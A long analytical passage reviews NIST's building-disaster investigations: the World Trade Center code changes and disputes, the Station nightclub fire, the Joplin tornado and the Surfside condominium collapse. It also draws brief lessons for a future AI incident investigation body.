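|---|---|---|
| One additional exit stair | Most buildings over 420 feet tall | Impact destroyed or blocked stairs, and there were too few for a full building |
| Fireproofing that sticks more firmly to steel | High-rises: nearly three times the old minimum strength, and nearly seven times above 420 feet | Impact knocked insulation off the steel |
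| Glowing markings along exit stairs | Most types of high-rise | People found parts of the stair routes hard to follow |
| A protected elevator for firefighters | Buildings with an occupied floor more than 120 feet up | Firefighters needed about two minutes to climb each floor |

Sunder counts more than 40 major code changes in less than five years and regards them as the investigation's greatest achievement. He led the work, so he is not a neutral judge, but the pace was unusual by the standard of Harris's earthquake example. NIST did not cause every improvement after 2001, however. The International Code Council had already raised the required fire resistance of the structure in buildings of 420 feet and higher from two hours to three, according to Green, on the basis of early information about the collapse. (The committee's own briefing paper gives the new figure as four hours.)

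### What owners resisted

Stairs take up floor space that an owner could otherwise rent out. The Building Owners and Managers Association, which represents commercial landlords, reviewed a draft of the recommendations. By NIST's count, it broadly agreed with 11 of the 30 and objected to six for reasons such as cost or insufficient risk. It found two too vague, misunderstood or wanted clarification on four, and did not comment on the other seven.

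The association's best argument against heavy spending was that tall buildings had an excellent safety record and the danger had hardly ever materialized. NIST answered that the record covered only about 30 years, while a building might stand for 100 and engineers routinely design for a hurricane expected once in 500 years. A 30-year record is weak evidence about events that rare. NIST added that the same threat has worse consequences in a taller building. This is a good answer, but it does not establish that any particular measure is worth its cost. NIST had not estimated the cost of its recommendations and left that to the code committees.

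Apartment buildings did not need the extra stair, and other buildings could omit it if they had elevators that occupants could safely use to escape. The elevator exception does not necessarily make buildings less safe. NIST had recommended considering protected elevators for evacuation, which would also help people who cannot manage 50 flights of stairs.

The requirement for wider stairs fared worse. The 2009 code raised the minimum stair width in buildings with sprinklers from 0.2 to 0.3 inches per person. The 2012 edition restored the lower figure for buildings with both sprinklers and a voice alarm system. New high-rises already had to have both, so this effectively reversed the increase for them.

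Some of the resistance came from within the federal government. Corbett told the House Committee on Science that, as he understood it, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, had opposed proposals for wider stairs in high-rises. The GSA was also helping to fund NIST's research on using elevators in emergencies and had agreed to try them in a federal building. NIST could not make another agency support its recommendations.

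One recommendation concerned owners exempt from local codes, such as the Port Authority. Boehlert read out a version under which these owners "should provide" at least the level of safety that the local code would require. In the weaker version that Harris submitted, they "should be encouraged to provide" it. Both versions called for an independent party to certify the building's safety, but Corbett and Green wanted a government inspector to do this.

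The new rules also did little for existing skyscrapers, since the International Building Code mainly governs new construction and major renovations. NIST urged owners to review their buildings without waiting for the codes to change, but owners were free to ignore this advice.

### The dispute over fireproofing

James Quintiere made the most detailed technical criticisms. He was a professor of fire protection engineering at the University of Maryland and had worked in NIST's fire program for 19 years, so NIST could hardly dismiss him as an outsider.

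Quintiere's main objection concerned the insulation. The builders had originally put about half an inch on the floor trusses. The specification rose to 1.5 inches in 1995, and NIST accepted a Port Authority figure of 2.5 inches for the floors that burned in the North Tower. Quintiere wanted to know how the designers chose the original thickness and why NIST had held no hearings on it. NIST had found no test data or technical basis for the original choice.

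The thickness of the insulation made little difference where the fires were worst if the planes had stripped it off, and Sunder called the question "moot" for those areas. But if much of it stayed on, thin insulation might have contributed to the collapse, and other buildings with similar floors might be at risk in an ordinary fire. Quintiere (2004), in *NIST conclusions on the WTC collapse mechanism reported on October 19, 2004*, challenged NIST's claim that the impacts had removed all the insulation from the core columns. A year later, he told Congress that NIST still had no satisfactory calculation or experiment to support the claim.

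Quintiere also pointed out that the recovered steel did not confirm the high temperatures in NIST's models. NIST acknowledged that its samples could not settle the matter and did not generalize from them, because they covered only about 3 percent of the outer columns and 1 percent of the core columns on the burning floors. That is a fair response, but it means a central part of the explanation depends on simulation. More steel from those floors might have resolved the disagreement. Quintiere thought NIST should have called the disposal of the steel a gross error.

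Two of his other criticisms concerned the fires. He thought NIST might have underestimated the weight of the North Tower's furnishings by a factor of three, which would mean the fires burned longer in each place. He also asked why NIST had not built and burned a replica of at least a quarter of a floor, when its largest office test involved only three workstations.

Quintiere said in 2005 that NIST had never acknowledged or answered his points. He was still pressing them in a paper for a 2007 workshop, according to the University of Maryland's *Prof. Quintiere questions NIST investigation of 9/11 WTC disaster* (2008). NIST's engineers responded about ten years after the attack, when the main code changes were already in print. *Response to Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology Investigation*, by Gann, Hamins and colleagues, appeared in a special issue of *Fire Technology*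 and addressed comments from several researchers, including Quintiere.

### Researchers or detectives

The families' representatives had fought for the investigation, but many found it slow and too secretive. Regenhard thanked NIST for its regular calls and meetings but said the result was not what she had hoped for. Weiner said it "took too long". In October 2005, Jeffrey expected to release draft reports on Building 7 the following spring, but they did not appear until August 2008. Part of the delay may have been technical, since one complete simulation of Building 7 took eight months.

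NIST held 23 public meetings and briefings and published drafts for comment. *NIST releases final WTC 7 investigation report* (2008) describes clarifications that came from readers around the world, none of which changed the main findings. But Regenhard wanted independent experts to have the underlying material so that they could try to duplicate the results. Corbett wanted NIST to give technical reasons whenever it accepted or rejected a public comment. He also said that there had been talk at one point of destroying the interview records. Jeffrey promised to release as much as the law, copyright, witnesses' privacy and the nondisclosure agreements allowed.

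More broadly, Corbett worried that NIST was the wrong agency for this work. He told the House Committee on Science that its staff were "exceptional scientists and engineers, not detectives", and that they tended to wait for information to come to them. He suggested giving the job to the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, an independent federal body that only investigates industrial accidents. He also cited Hurricane Katrina, after which NIST sent engineers to the Gulf Coast in 2005 without invoking the Act. Jeffrey replied that other legal authorities suited that task better because they also covered bridges, water plants and buildings that were damaged but had not failed. He said NIST would use subpoenas "without hesitation" if it needed them.

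Corbett's criticism is strongest on questions about people's decisions. NIST was well equipped to determine how a heated floor pulls on a column, but finding out why someone in the 1960s thought half an inch of insulation was enough required searching old correspondence and questioning people persistently. The Bureau had been unable to answer a similar question after the Hyatt Regency collapse. This time NIST could demand documents and hold hearings, and critics who had followed the work closely thought it had used those powers too little.

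### The model that outsiders cannot run

NIST refused to release some of the computer inputs behind its collapse simulations when someone requested them, because the Director had found that disclosure might jeopardize public safety. The Act bans disclosure in that case. NIST explains that the files contain detailed models of how the building's parts connect, which it had validated against actual events. Someone could use them to predict how a similar building would collapse, and so plan its destruction. In 2011 a federal court in Washington upheld the decision.

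The concern has some basis, since the investigation began with a terrorist attack on buildings. But the secrecy covers the connection models, which an independent engineer would most want to examine because NIST's explanation for Building 7 depends on a girder coming off its support at one connection. Outsiders can read NIST's description of its method, compare the results with the videos and build their own model. If their model behaves differently, they cannot run NIST's to find out why.

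The court ruled only on whether NIST could keep the files secret, not on whether the simulation was right. NIST had an advisory committee and outside contractors to scrutinize the work, but it had chosen them itself. NIST's refusal to release the files has also given believers in a controlled demolition a lasting grievance, and some of them cite it in the comments below Sunder's article as a reason to distrust the whole investigation.

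## The Station nightclub fire and the Joplin tornado

NIST's next two completed investigations under the Act dealt with a fire in a small nightclub and with a tornado. The nightclub rules changed within five months of the fire, almost two years before NIST published its final report. The tornado rules took more than ten years, and NIST had to do much of the underlying research itself.

### Investigating during a prosecution

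On February 20, 2003, a band set off fireworks at the start of its show at The Station, a single-story wooden nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. Sparks lit polyurethane foam on the walls around the stage. Smoke reached the exits in little more than a minute, a crush blocked the main entrance soon after, and 100 people died.

A week later NIST established a team of four, three from its own staff and one from FEMA. State authorities were conducting a criminal investigation, which took priority over NIST's. As a result, according to *Report of the Technical Investigation of The Station Nightclub Fire* (Grosshandler, Bryner and colleagues, 2005), the team got no physical evidence from the scene, interviewed only a few witnesses and never saw the medical examiner's reports. A grand jury had returned indictments, and the trial was still pending when NIST published the report. Civil suits,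 over which NIST did not yet have priority, also limited the team's access.

The foam was probably the most important evidence the team lacked. Manufacturers can treat polyurethane foam to resist fire, and a chemical analysis would have shown whether the club's foam was treated. NIST instead bought samples of both kinds and aimed fireworks at them. The untreated foam caught fire within about 10 seconds, while the treated foam and bare plywood did not catch fire. Since the club's foam had also caught fire within seconds, NIST concluded that it behaved like the untreated kind. The inference seems sound, but it depends on a good record of how the fire began.

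NIST had exceptionally good evidence about the Station nightclub fire. As at the Hyatt Regency, a television crew happened to be there, and WPRI-TV gave NIST the complete video. The *Providence Journal* shared information from its survivor interviews and had worked out how 248 of the roughly 350 people who escaped got out. The state Attorney General's office released a diagram of where rescuers had found 96 of the dead. With this help, the team could reconstruct the fire and the evacuation fairly well. But without the medical examiner's reports, it could not tell how many people had died from heat, from poisonous gas or from the crush.

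### Burning a copy of the stage

NIST rebuilt about a fifth of the club at full size in its fire laboratory. The copy included the raised stage, the alcove where the drummer sat and part of the main floor, with plywood paneling, carpet and untreated foam. Electric matches lit the foam at both outer corners of the alcove. The team burned this room once without working sprinklers and once with them, while instruments recorded the temperature, heat and gases every second.

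The results below come from two points on the main floor, 22 and 28 feet from the foam-covered wall.

| Measurement, 4.5 feet above the floor | Dangerous level | Time to reach it without sprinklers | Result with sprinklers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flux (heat arriving at a surface) | Above 2.5 kW per square meter | 61 seconds | Below 0.32 kW per square meter |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Above 0.02% | 71 to 75 seconds | Below 0.004% |
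| Temperature | Above 250°F | 71 to 76 seconds | Below about 75°F |
| Carbon monoxide | Above 0.5% | 82 to 92 seconds | Below 0.04% |
| Oxygen | Below 12% | 85 to 87 seconds | Above 20.6% at the one point with a working analyzer |

The first sprinkler opened after 23 seconds, and two more within the next four seconds. The room stayed survivable at head height for the rest of the test.

Fire engineers expect the levels for heat, temperature and oxygen to incapacitate people quickly. For the two poisonous gases, NIST used the lowest concentration that had reportedly killed someone in five minutes. Reaching one of these levels would not have killed everyone in the room immediately, but without sprinklers the room passed all five in about a minute and a half.

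NIST ran each test only once, and the two tests used different types of sprinkler. The working sprinklers were a quick-response type. In the other test, NIST fitted standard sprinklers with no water supply to see when they would open, and the first opened after 33 seconds, about ten seconds later than the quick-response type. That is a long time in a fire like this, so the comparison does not show how well standard sprinklers would have worked. But the difference seems very unlikely to overturn the main result. NIST also used the tests to check its computer model of the fire, then simulated the whole club with and without sprinklers, with similar results.

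### Ninety seconds to get out

The people in the club reacted quickly. The first of them recognized the danger about 24 seconds after the foam caught fire, and most began to leave when the band stopped playing at 30 seconds. The fire alarm sounded 11 seconds later. The first fire engine arrived less than five minutes after the first emergency call, but NIST concluded that the fire department could have done nothing to save the building.

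Press reports put the number of people inside the club at between 440 and 458, slightly more than the 420 or so its exits would have allowed under the 2003 model codes. But more than half the crowd headed for the main entrance, where a crush developed as people tried to get through a single 36-inch doorway to reach the double doors to the outside.

NIST simulated the evacuation with two commercial programs, placing 420 people in the building and sending each to the nearest exit. Even in the most favorable case, where there was no smoke, every exit stayed open and everyone started moving immediately, the club took 188 seconds to empty in one program and 202 in the other. After 90 seconds, 166 to 208 people were still inside.

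Arguably the investigation's most useful finding was that a nightclub could have as many exits as the latest model codes required, admit no more people than they allowed, and still have no chance of emptying before a fire like this one became deadly. Better doors would have been of limited help. NIST simulated an evacuation in which the exit beside the stage closed after 30 seconds, but the inner doorway was twice as wide and no crush formed. Between 173 and 201 people were still inside at 90 seconds.

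Another simulation came closer to the real events by closing the stage exit at 30 seconds and blocking the main entrance at 90. In it, 91 people left through the main entrance, the same number the *Providence Journal* had counted. Grosshandler and colleagues considered the results consistent with the newspaper's figures. But the newspaper had traced only about 70 percent of the survivors, so the true number was probably higher and the agreement less close than it looks.

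Based on this work, NIST recommended that codes allow no more than 90 seconds for evacuating a club of this size or smaller. It said designers should assume that one exit will be unusable, and that the main entrance should be able to handle two-thirds of the crowd. It also wanted codes to stop allowing narrower exits in nightclubs with sprinklers.

### The rules changed before NIST reported

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) had already acted by the time NIST made these recommendations. Biechman traces its new rules to a public forum and a special meeting of one of its technical committees in NFPA's comments to NIST. NFPA approved the rules in July 2003 as interim amendments, using an emergency procedure that avoids waiting for the next edition of a code. They took effect on August 15, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ECB 2004-3* (2004), a bulletin that applied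 them to the Army's clubs. *Case Study Nightclub Fires* (2021) records that they became permanent in the 2006 editions.

The amendments required sprinklers in all new nightclubs and in existing ones that hold more than 100 people. They also required trained crowd managers and regular exit inspections, and restricted standing-room events for more than 250 people unless someone had first assessed the venue's safety.

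Rhode Island moved just as fast. A legislative commission reported in June 2003, and that year the state passed a law that adopted NFPA's codes, including the amendments, and gave fire marshals more power. The commission had also called for an end to the exemption for older buildings. Places of assembly for more than 300 people had until July 1, 2005 to install sprinklers, and those for 151 to 300 had another year.

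NIST published its final report in June 2005, weeks before the first of these deadlines. NIST acknowledged that seven of its ten recommendations supported and added to steps that Rhode Island or the code bodies had already taken. The other three called for research. NIST's March draft had gone further than NFPA on one point by calling for sprinklers in every existing nightclub. The final version exempted existing clubs with an occupancy limit of 100 or fewer, matching the rule NFPA had passed two years earlier.

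So the investigation did not start the main reform, but it did supply strong evidence that the sprinkler rule would work in this type of fire, which could help a state official facing club owners who object to the cost. It also produced figures on evacuation, where the code bodies had made less progress. In September 2003 the International Code Council rejected several proposals to enlarge main entrances or allow more floor space per person, mainly because they lacked enough technical justification. NIST's simulations addressed this problem, but they came 21 months after the hearing. Even then, NIST thought some of its proposals on exits needed more research before anyone could formally submit them.

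### What happened in existing clubs

A rule that covers only new nightclubs does little to make the thousands already open safer. The Station's building dated from about 1946, and even the 2003 model codes would not have required its owners to install sprinklers.

The best evidence on existing clubs covers cities and larger towns rather than whole states. It comes from an evaluation that NIST sponsored and that NFPA and an affiliated research foundation carried out, which Kimball (2014) circulated in draft as *NCST Recommendation Impact Pilot Study*. The evaluation relied on an earlier NFPA survey of fire departments that each protected at least 50,000 people. About a third of the departments replied, and around 80 percent of those had sprinkler requirements in line with NIST's recommendation. Half of the departments with requirements had changed them after 2003.

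The 80 percent figure is probably too high for existing clubs, because the survey question did not separate them from new ones. Two-thirds of the departments used the International Fire Code for existing clubs, and as of 2014 that code had no specific sprinkler requirement for them. The evaluators estimated that up to 60 percent of departments were in places that fell short of NIST's recommendation on keeping codes for existing buildings up to date, but this counts every department whose code they could not check as falling short. NFPA also had an interest in the result, because its own code had adopted the sprinkler rule for existing clubs and a competitor's had not.

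About 81 percent of the departments believed all or most of their nightclubs complied with the local sprinkler rules, but only 35 percent inspected clubs specifically to check. The survey left out towns the size of West Warwick, which had fewer than 30,000 people. In a separate NFPA survey, more than a third of fire departments serving under 2,500 people reported that nobody inspected buildings for fire code violations.

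In its *Full list of recommendations*, published with the final report, NIST promised to track adoption on a special website. But ten years later, *Pilot Demonstration of an Impact Evaluation Protocol* (Hall, Karter and colleagues, 2015), the final version of the evaluation, reported that there had been no systematic way to measure what NIST's recommendations achieved. An agency that cannot require anyone to adopt its recommendations has particular reason to track who does.

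### The Joplin tornado

A tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, on May 22, 2011, killing 161 people, injuring more than 1,000 and damaging about 8,000 buildings. It was the deadliest single tornado since official records began in 1950, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *NIST Investigation of Joplin, Mo., Tornado Details Proposed Measures for Saving Lives* (2013).

NIST spent two years investigating the Joplin tornado. Buildings' *NIST Examines Building Performance During Joplin Tornado* describes the investigation as the first scientific study of a tornado to cover the storm, building performance, human behavior and emergency communications together. The team examined how each of these affected who survived. It also studied the wind and debris, and the places where people had sheltered at home.

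Combining these subjects made sense because a death in a tornado can have several causes. Suppose a family ignores a siren because earlier warnings were false alarms, and the tornado then blows the roof off their house. A structural engineer might recommend a stronger roof, and an emergency manager a clearer warning. Either could have saved the family, but a study of the roof alone would miss the need for a clearer warning.

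Kuligowski, Lombardo and colleagues (2013), in *Draft Final Report, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Technical Investigation*, set out 47 findings and 16 recommendations. (Erica Kuligowski had also run the evacuation simulations for The Station.) The recommendations covered four areas:

- measuring tornadoes and the hazard they pose;
- designing buildings to resist them;
- sheltering the public;
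- making emergency communications better and more consistent.

NIST published the final report in March 2014, after public comments had led to clarifications but no change in the major findings or the recommendations.

NFPA had been able to tell nightclub owners to install a product that already existed, but several of the Joplin recommendations called for things that had yet to be developed. The first was for equipment that could measure the winds inside real tornadoes, including near the ground, in enough detail for engineers to use, and NIST listed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration as the lead agency. NIST was also the first to recommend that code and standards bodies develop rules for designing buildings to withstand tornadoes.

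### From a tornado to a number

In the United States, engineers usually take the forces that a building must resist from ASCE 7, a standard published by the American Society of Civil Engineers. For ordinary wind, they read the wind speed at the building's location from a map and use it to calculate the pressure on the walls and roof. Until the 2022 edition, ASCE 7 had no chapter on tornado loads, so an engineer who wanted to design for a tornado had no agreed wind speed to start from.

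One reason for leaving tornadoes out was the belief that no affordable building could survive one. The International Code Council's *ASCE 7-22 Tornado Loads Briefing* (2023) uses NIST's analysis to counter this belief. Between 1995 and 2016, the United States had more than 1,200 tornadoes a year, and about 97 percent were in the three weakest of the six categories, with winds of up to 135 miles per hour. Even at Joplin, where the tornado reached the highest category, 72 percent of the area it crossed had winds no stronger than that.

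These figures are good evidence that designing for tornadoes is worthwhile. They are less reassuring about deaths, because a single violent tornado can kill more people than hundreds of weak ones. A building designed for winds of 135 miles per hour might still fail in the worst part of a storm like Joplin's.

The team's successors at NIST then had to work out how likely tornado winds of a given speed were to hit a given building. They mapped this hazard for the contiguous states using a statistical analysis of more than 60 years of tornado records. The maps were the first tornado hazard maps to account for a building's size, since a larger building is more likely to be hit. A tornado with a path 100 yards wide hits a garden shed only if the center of the path passes within about 50 yards of it. The same tornado hits a hospital 100 yards wide if the center passes within 100 yards of the middle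 of the building, which is about twice as likely.

NIST also did much of the work of turning the maps into a standard. Marc Levitan, who led the Joplin investigation according to Government Technology, chaired the ASCE committee that wrote the tornado chapter, and ASCE (2022) credits NIST with leading the development of criteria that codes could adopt. This kept the investigators' knowledge available for a decade and avoided the problem that followed the World Trade Center investigation, when code committees received recommendations they could not use as written. But the same agency investigated the disaster, recommended a new rule, produced the data for it and supplied the chair of the committee that wrote it. ASCE's consensus procedures were the main safeguard against an early NIST mistake reaching the standard.

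The new standard, ASCE 7-22, was published on December 1, 2021, according to ENR's *Tornado-Resistant Building Design Premieres in ASCE 7-22*. Its tornado chapter applies to hospitals, large schools and other buildings in the standard's two highest risk categories, so it does not cover ordinary houses. The 2024 International Building Code incorporated the tornado requirements. NIST commissioned a study of how adopting them would affect commercial and institutional construction. This was an improvement on the World Trade Center recommendations, which had come without cost estimates.

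States and cities still had to adopt the new code. In 2022 ASCE reported that most communities were not expected to make the standard law until about 2025, 14 years after the tornado.

### Why one took months and the other a decade

| Step | The Station | Joplin |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | February 2003 | May 2011 |
| First new national rule | July 2003, NFPA's interim amendments | December 2021, ASCE 7-22 |
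| NIST's final report | June 2005 | March 2014 |
| Regular edition of a model code | 2006, NFPA's codes | 2024, International Building Code |

The main difference was that a remedy for nightclub fires already existed. Manufacturers sold sprinklers, NFPA had a standard for installing them, and fire engineers knew how fast untreated foam burned. NFPA's committee only had to decide which clubs needed sprinklers. After Joplin, a committee that wanted to act immediately would have had no wind speed to put in a rule. Someone first had to analyze decades of records, which a measurement agency with permanent research staff is well suited to do.

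A known remedy does not guarantee quick action, though. Grosshandler and colleagues list dozens of earlier disasters in nightclubs and other places of assembly, including a 1990 fire at the Happy Land Social Club in New York that killed 87 people. Engineers already knew that sprinklers work, and the codes could have required them in existing clubs long before 2003. The codes seem to have changed because, after 100 deaths at The Station, owners found it much harder to argue that the cost was unreasonable.

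Measurement took up only part of the decade after Joplin. Some of the delay came from the schedule of ASCE 7, which comes out every few years. The 2016 edition appeared two years after NIST's final report, which left little time to develop a new type of load, and the next opportunity was the 2022 edition.

An AI investigation team could face both situations, since some failures would have an obvious fix and others would involve risks that nobody can yet measure. For the first kind, the nightclub case suggests publishing useful results as soon as they are ready. NIST could not have finished its full report by the International Code Council's hearing in September 2003, seven months after the fire. But the evacuation simulations needed little more than a floor plan, door widths and a reasonable estimate of the crowd size, none of which depended on evidence the prosecutors were holding. Early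 results might have given the committee some of the technical justification it said was missing.

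## The Champlain Towers South collapse

Shortly after 1 a.m. on June 24, 2021, the pool deck of Champlain Towers South, a 12-story condominium building in Surfside, Florida, fell into the garage beneath it. Minutes later, the middle and east parts of the tower collapsed. The collapse killed 98 people, aged 1 to 92, according to KPBS's *Five years after the Surfside condo collapse, killing 98, what's changed?* (2026). There had been no storm or explosion, and the building had stood for 40 years.

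NIST had the wreckage, and it had the powers of the 2002 Act from the first week. It announced the cause in June 2026 but had not yet published its final report and recommendations when it briefed its advisory committee that September. By then the victims' families had long since settled their lawsuits, and Florida had changed its condominium law.

### Getting hold of the debris

The Congressional Research Service reported that week that NIST had first sent six people to preserve evidence and help decide whether a full investigation was worthwhile. At that stage they relied on the local authorities' cooperation. The decision depended partly on whether other buildings used the same materials and type of construction. Champlain Towers South had flat concrete slabs resting directly on columns, a common design, so the lessons could apply widely. NIST's Acting Director established a team on June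 30, six days after the collapse, according to NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Act Annual Report Fiscal Year (FY) 2025*.

Rescue crews were meanwhile taking the rubble apart. ENR's *NIST Transfers Champlain Towers Collapse Evidence to Local Police* describes how NIST and the Miami-Dade police drew up guidance on which pieces the crews should set aside, while remote sensing helped record where the pieces had lain. NIST needed good records because it could not find any drawings of the building as built. More than 600 pieces were preserved as evidence.

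The police homicide bureau first held the debris as part of its investigation into the deaths, and gave NIST access. NIST took custody in January 2022, and the police kept access. NIST's team cut concrete cores and lengths of reinforcing steel from the pieces, and returned the debris to the police in November 2024 after finishing its measurements and tests.

NIST had far better access to evidence than after the Station nightclub fire, when it got no physical evidence from the scene. This was probably because Rhode Island's prosecutors were preparing for a trial, while the police in Florida were willing to share. The Act does not guarantee that police will be as helpful in the next investigation.

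### Testing two dozen theories

The team examined about two dozen scenarios for where and why the collapse began, and ranked them as evidence came in. It divided the technical work into six projects covering the building's history, the physical evidence, remote sensing, materials, the ground and the structure.

Many residents suspected the construction of 87 Park, an 18-story condominium next door, completed in 2019. Its builders had driven steel sheets into the ground about nine feet from Champlain Towers South's basement wall, and people inside had felt the vibrations. To check this, NIST's team obtained vibration records from the time, measured how quickly the ground absorbed vibration, and simulated the effect on the building. In technical findings released in June, NIST (2026) reports that the vibrations reaching the critical parts of the pool deck were too small to damage them, although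 people would certainly have noticed them. NIST also found that sinkholes, foundation failure, storm surge and the roof work under way in 2021 most probably did not contribute significantly to the collapse.

NIST still had to examine the pool deck itself. It hired a design firm to check the original drawings against the building codes in force when the tower was designed and current ones. It then had to work out how much load each slab-column connection was carrying in June 2021 and how much it could still bear.

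The team estimated the load with a detailed computer model of the deck. To measure the strength of the connections, a university laboratory built eight full-size copies of typical ones, each with a section of column and a slab ten and a half feet square. It mixed the concrete to the original recipe, with stone from the Miami-area source that had probably supplied the builders. The laboratory corroded the steel in some of the copies with salt water and an electric current, then loaded each copy with eight hydraulic jacks until it broke.

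To combine the two, NIST used critical shear crack theory, which European codes also use. As the load on a slab grows, it tilts more steeply near the column and a diagonal crack opens inside the concrete. The wider the crack, the less force can pass across it. An engineer can therefore plot two curves against the slab's tilt, one for the load on the connection and one for the load the connection can bear. If the curves cross, the connection should fail. Engineers call this a punching shear failure because the slab breaks around the column, which appears to punch through it.

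### Three weeks of warning

The analysis identified six connections that may have failed first. Photographs and the memories of people who used the building pointed to two of them.

| Time before the tower fell | What people saw or recorded | NIST's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About three weeks | A planter wall cracked and shifted, and a gate beside it jammed after one side dropped by less than half an inch | The first connection failed |
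| About one week | The gate jammed again, now about an inch out of line, and water ran down all four sides of a nearby garage column | The second connection failed |
| About six minutes | Residents saw the street-level parking deck collapsing or already down | Neighboring connections failed under the extra load |
| Four to five minutes | Residents saw the pool deck falling, section by section, toward the tower | The deck tore away from the tower and damaged two joints |
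| None | Security cameras recorded the tower sagging, then dropping | The two joints crushed and the columns above them fell |

The slab did not fall when the first two connections failed, because the surrounding deck held it up. This made the neighboring connections much more likely to fail.

So many people died because the collapse spread from the pool deck to the tower through two joints at the tower's edge. Each joint carried the weight of 13 stories, but its concrete was weaker than the concrete in the column above and below it, and it lacked most of the steel ties that could have kept the column's bars from buckling. The university built two copies of the joint, put 650,000 pounds on each, and then broke away the part that represented the pool deck. The joint lost its strength and the column began to drop.

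Video supports this explanation. Only some of the tower's windows had hurricane shutters, which gave one strip of the facade a distinctive outline. In the first frame that shows the collapse, the strip has dropped about 100 inches but kept its shape. The columns must therefore have failed below the strip, under the third floor, which fits with failure at the joints.

NIST does not claim to know the exact order in which the rest of the deck failed. The account of the first failure also depends a good deal on what witnesses remembered, though a photograph taken 14 months earlier shows the planter undamaged. Some interviews were still outstanding more than four years after the collapse, when witnesses may no longer reliably remember details such as how far a gate had dropped.

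### A weak building from the start

The most serious problems dated from the building's design and construction. In some places the design gave the deck less than half the strength that the original code required. The builders then departed from the drawings. They generally placed the top layer of steel about two inches below the surface instead of three-quarters of an inch, and at that depth it did much less to stop the slab bending. The drawings called for four of the 16 bars in each direction to pass over the column, but in one piece of the deck only two did. Nobody has records showing whether the engineer approved these changes or whether an inspector saw them, so NIST is missing evidence, as the Bureau was when it could not get the calculations for the Hyatt Regency.

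In its Surfside findings, NIST reports how far the design fell short of the code and leaves others to decide who was responsible, which gives a good idea of how it interprets the limit on finding fault.

Owners added weight over the years. The deck had large planters that did not appear on the drawings. A major repair in 1996 and 1997, meant to deal with cracks, leaks and rust, also added new paving and sand to a deck that was already too weak.

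None of this explains why the building fell in 2021 and not in 1991. NIST found no sudden event that could have triggered the collapse and concluded that corrosion of the steel had most likely used up what little strength was left. That inference is reasonable, especially after NIST had ruled out so much else, but it is the least secure part of the explanation. The team recovered few steel samples from some of the most critical connections, so it relied on pieces from nearby, many with moderate to heavy corrosion, and on laboratory tests showing that moderate corrosion can weaken a connection considerably. Concrete loaded close to its limit can also fail after a delay without any change in the load. NIST thinks this might explain why the tower fell on that particular day, though not why it stood for 40 years.

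### The courts and Florida did not wait

The families' lawsuits moved much faster than the investigation. FOX 35's *Federal report finds Surfside condo collapse began weeks before building fell* reports that the death and injury claims settled for more than $1 billion. A Miami-Dade judge approved the settlement in June 2022, five months after NIST took custody of the debris and four years before NIST announced a cause. The parties could settle before the cause was known because each only had to judge the risk of losing at trial, where NIST's report would have been inadmissible anyway.

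The main Surfside case was already over when Congress gave NIST's teams priority over civil suits that August. The collapse therefore provides little evidence of how the new clause would work against a determined plaintiff or insurer.

Florida's legislature also acted in 2022, requiring condominium associations to hold adequate reserves for major structural repairs and making structural inspections compulsory for condominium buildings of three or more stories, generally once they are 30 years old. Some owners then received very large bills, and the legislature relaxed some of the reserve rules in 2025 after complaints about the cost.

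Florida's legislators already knew that old concrete near the sea needs maintenance. Reserves would help to pay for waterproofing, and if NIST is right about corrosion, better waterproofing might have kept the pool deck standing for longer. In that sense the state's reforms addressed the right problem, and waiting five years for a federal report would have been a mistake.

The reforms addressed only part of the problem. An inspection under the 2022 law begins with a visual examination, and the engineer must investigate further only after finding signs of substantial deterioration. A visual examination would not reveal that a slab had half the strength it should have, or that its steel was more than an inch too low. Champlain Towers South had a major repair 15 years after it opened, and that repair made the deck heavier. A fully funded association could make the same mistake unless somebody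 first checks whether the original structure was strong enough.

A late report can still be useful if the first reforms were based on an incomplete diagnosis. NIST's findings give Florida a reason to add a review of the original design, at least for buildings with similar slabs. Many of those buildings will be in use for decades. The same delay would be far more damaging for AI, because developers may have withdrawn the system under investigation, and several of its successors, before the investigation ended.

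### Why it took so long

Under an early timeline reported by the Miami Herald, NIST was to publish the draft report by September 2024. NIST later postponed it to 2025 and then, in September 2024, to spring 2026. After spring 2026 had passed, NIST released its technical findings without a draft report. The Miami Herald noted then that a draft and a final version, with recommendations for building codes and condominium associations, were still to come.

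The lead investigator, Judith Mitrani-Reiser, acknowledged "technical and programmatic delays" in 2024, according to Local 10's *Feds delay release of report into the cause of 2021 Surfside building* (2024). ENR's *NIST Report on Champlain Towers Collapse Delayed to 2026* attributes six to seven months of delay to interviews, access to public records, staffing and the complicated tests of slabs and columns. The advisory committee's minutes, NCSTAC (2024), record that the laboratory had trouble making the full-size copies, key staff had left, and NIST had waited for approval of its questions for witnesses. The committee said delays were "not unexpected" in such complex work.

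Some of the delay was unavoidable. The rescue could not be rushed, replicas had to match the original to be useful, and the pandemic made evidence harder to collect. But other delays were administrative. NIST had to wait for permission to interview people, and it placed more than 35 contracts and work orders for the investigation under the government's normal procurement rules. An agency that expects to investigate disasters could get interview forms approved and put laboratories under contract before the next one happens.

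The investigation was slow and expensive. It cost about $5.76 million in fiscal 2025 alone, over a third of what Congress provided for the entire World Trade Center investigation, before adjusting for inflation. The money came from a $40 million appropriation from 2023 that also had to cover other investigations and research on resilience standards.

Pablo Langesfeld, whose daughter and son-in-law died in the collapse, told the committee at its September 2024 meeting, "We don't need more hypotheses. We need solid and concrete answers," the Miami Herald reported. He also wanted NIST to treat the land as a crime scene. After the findings came out, a critic from a victim's family told WTXL that people had known about the pool deck and the garage for years. Some engineers had a similar reaction. *NIST Releases Technical Findings on What Caused the 2021 Partial Collapse* (2026), a post on an American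 Society of Civil Engineers forum, notes that many of the points had appeared in the previous year's preliminary findings, but describes the early warning signs as new.

The critics are right that NIST had the outline early. By March 2024 it had concluded that the deck failed more than four minutes before the tower, and its 2025 update included a nearly final version of the design check. The later work established how the failure spread from the deck to the tower, and it greatly weakened the case against the neighboring construction site. The first result matters to anyone designing a building with an attached deck, and the second to anyone building next to an old building. But engineers and code committees had to wait for recommendations even on the parts that NIST had largely settled by 2025.

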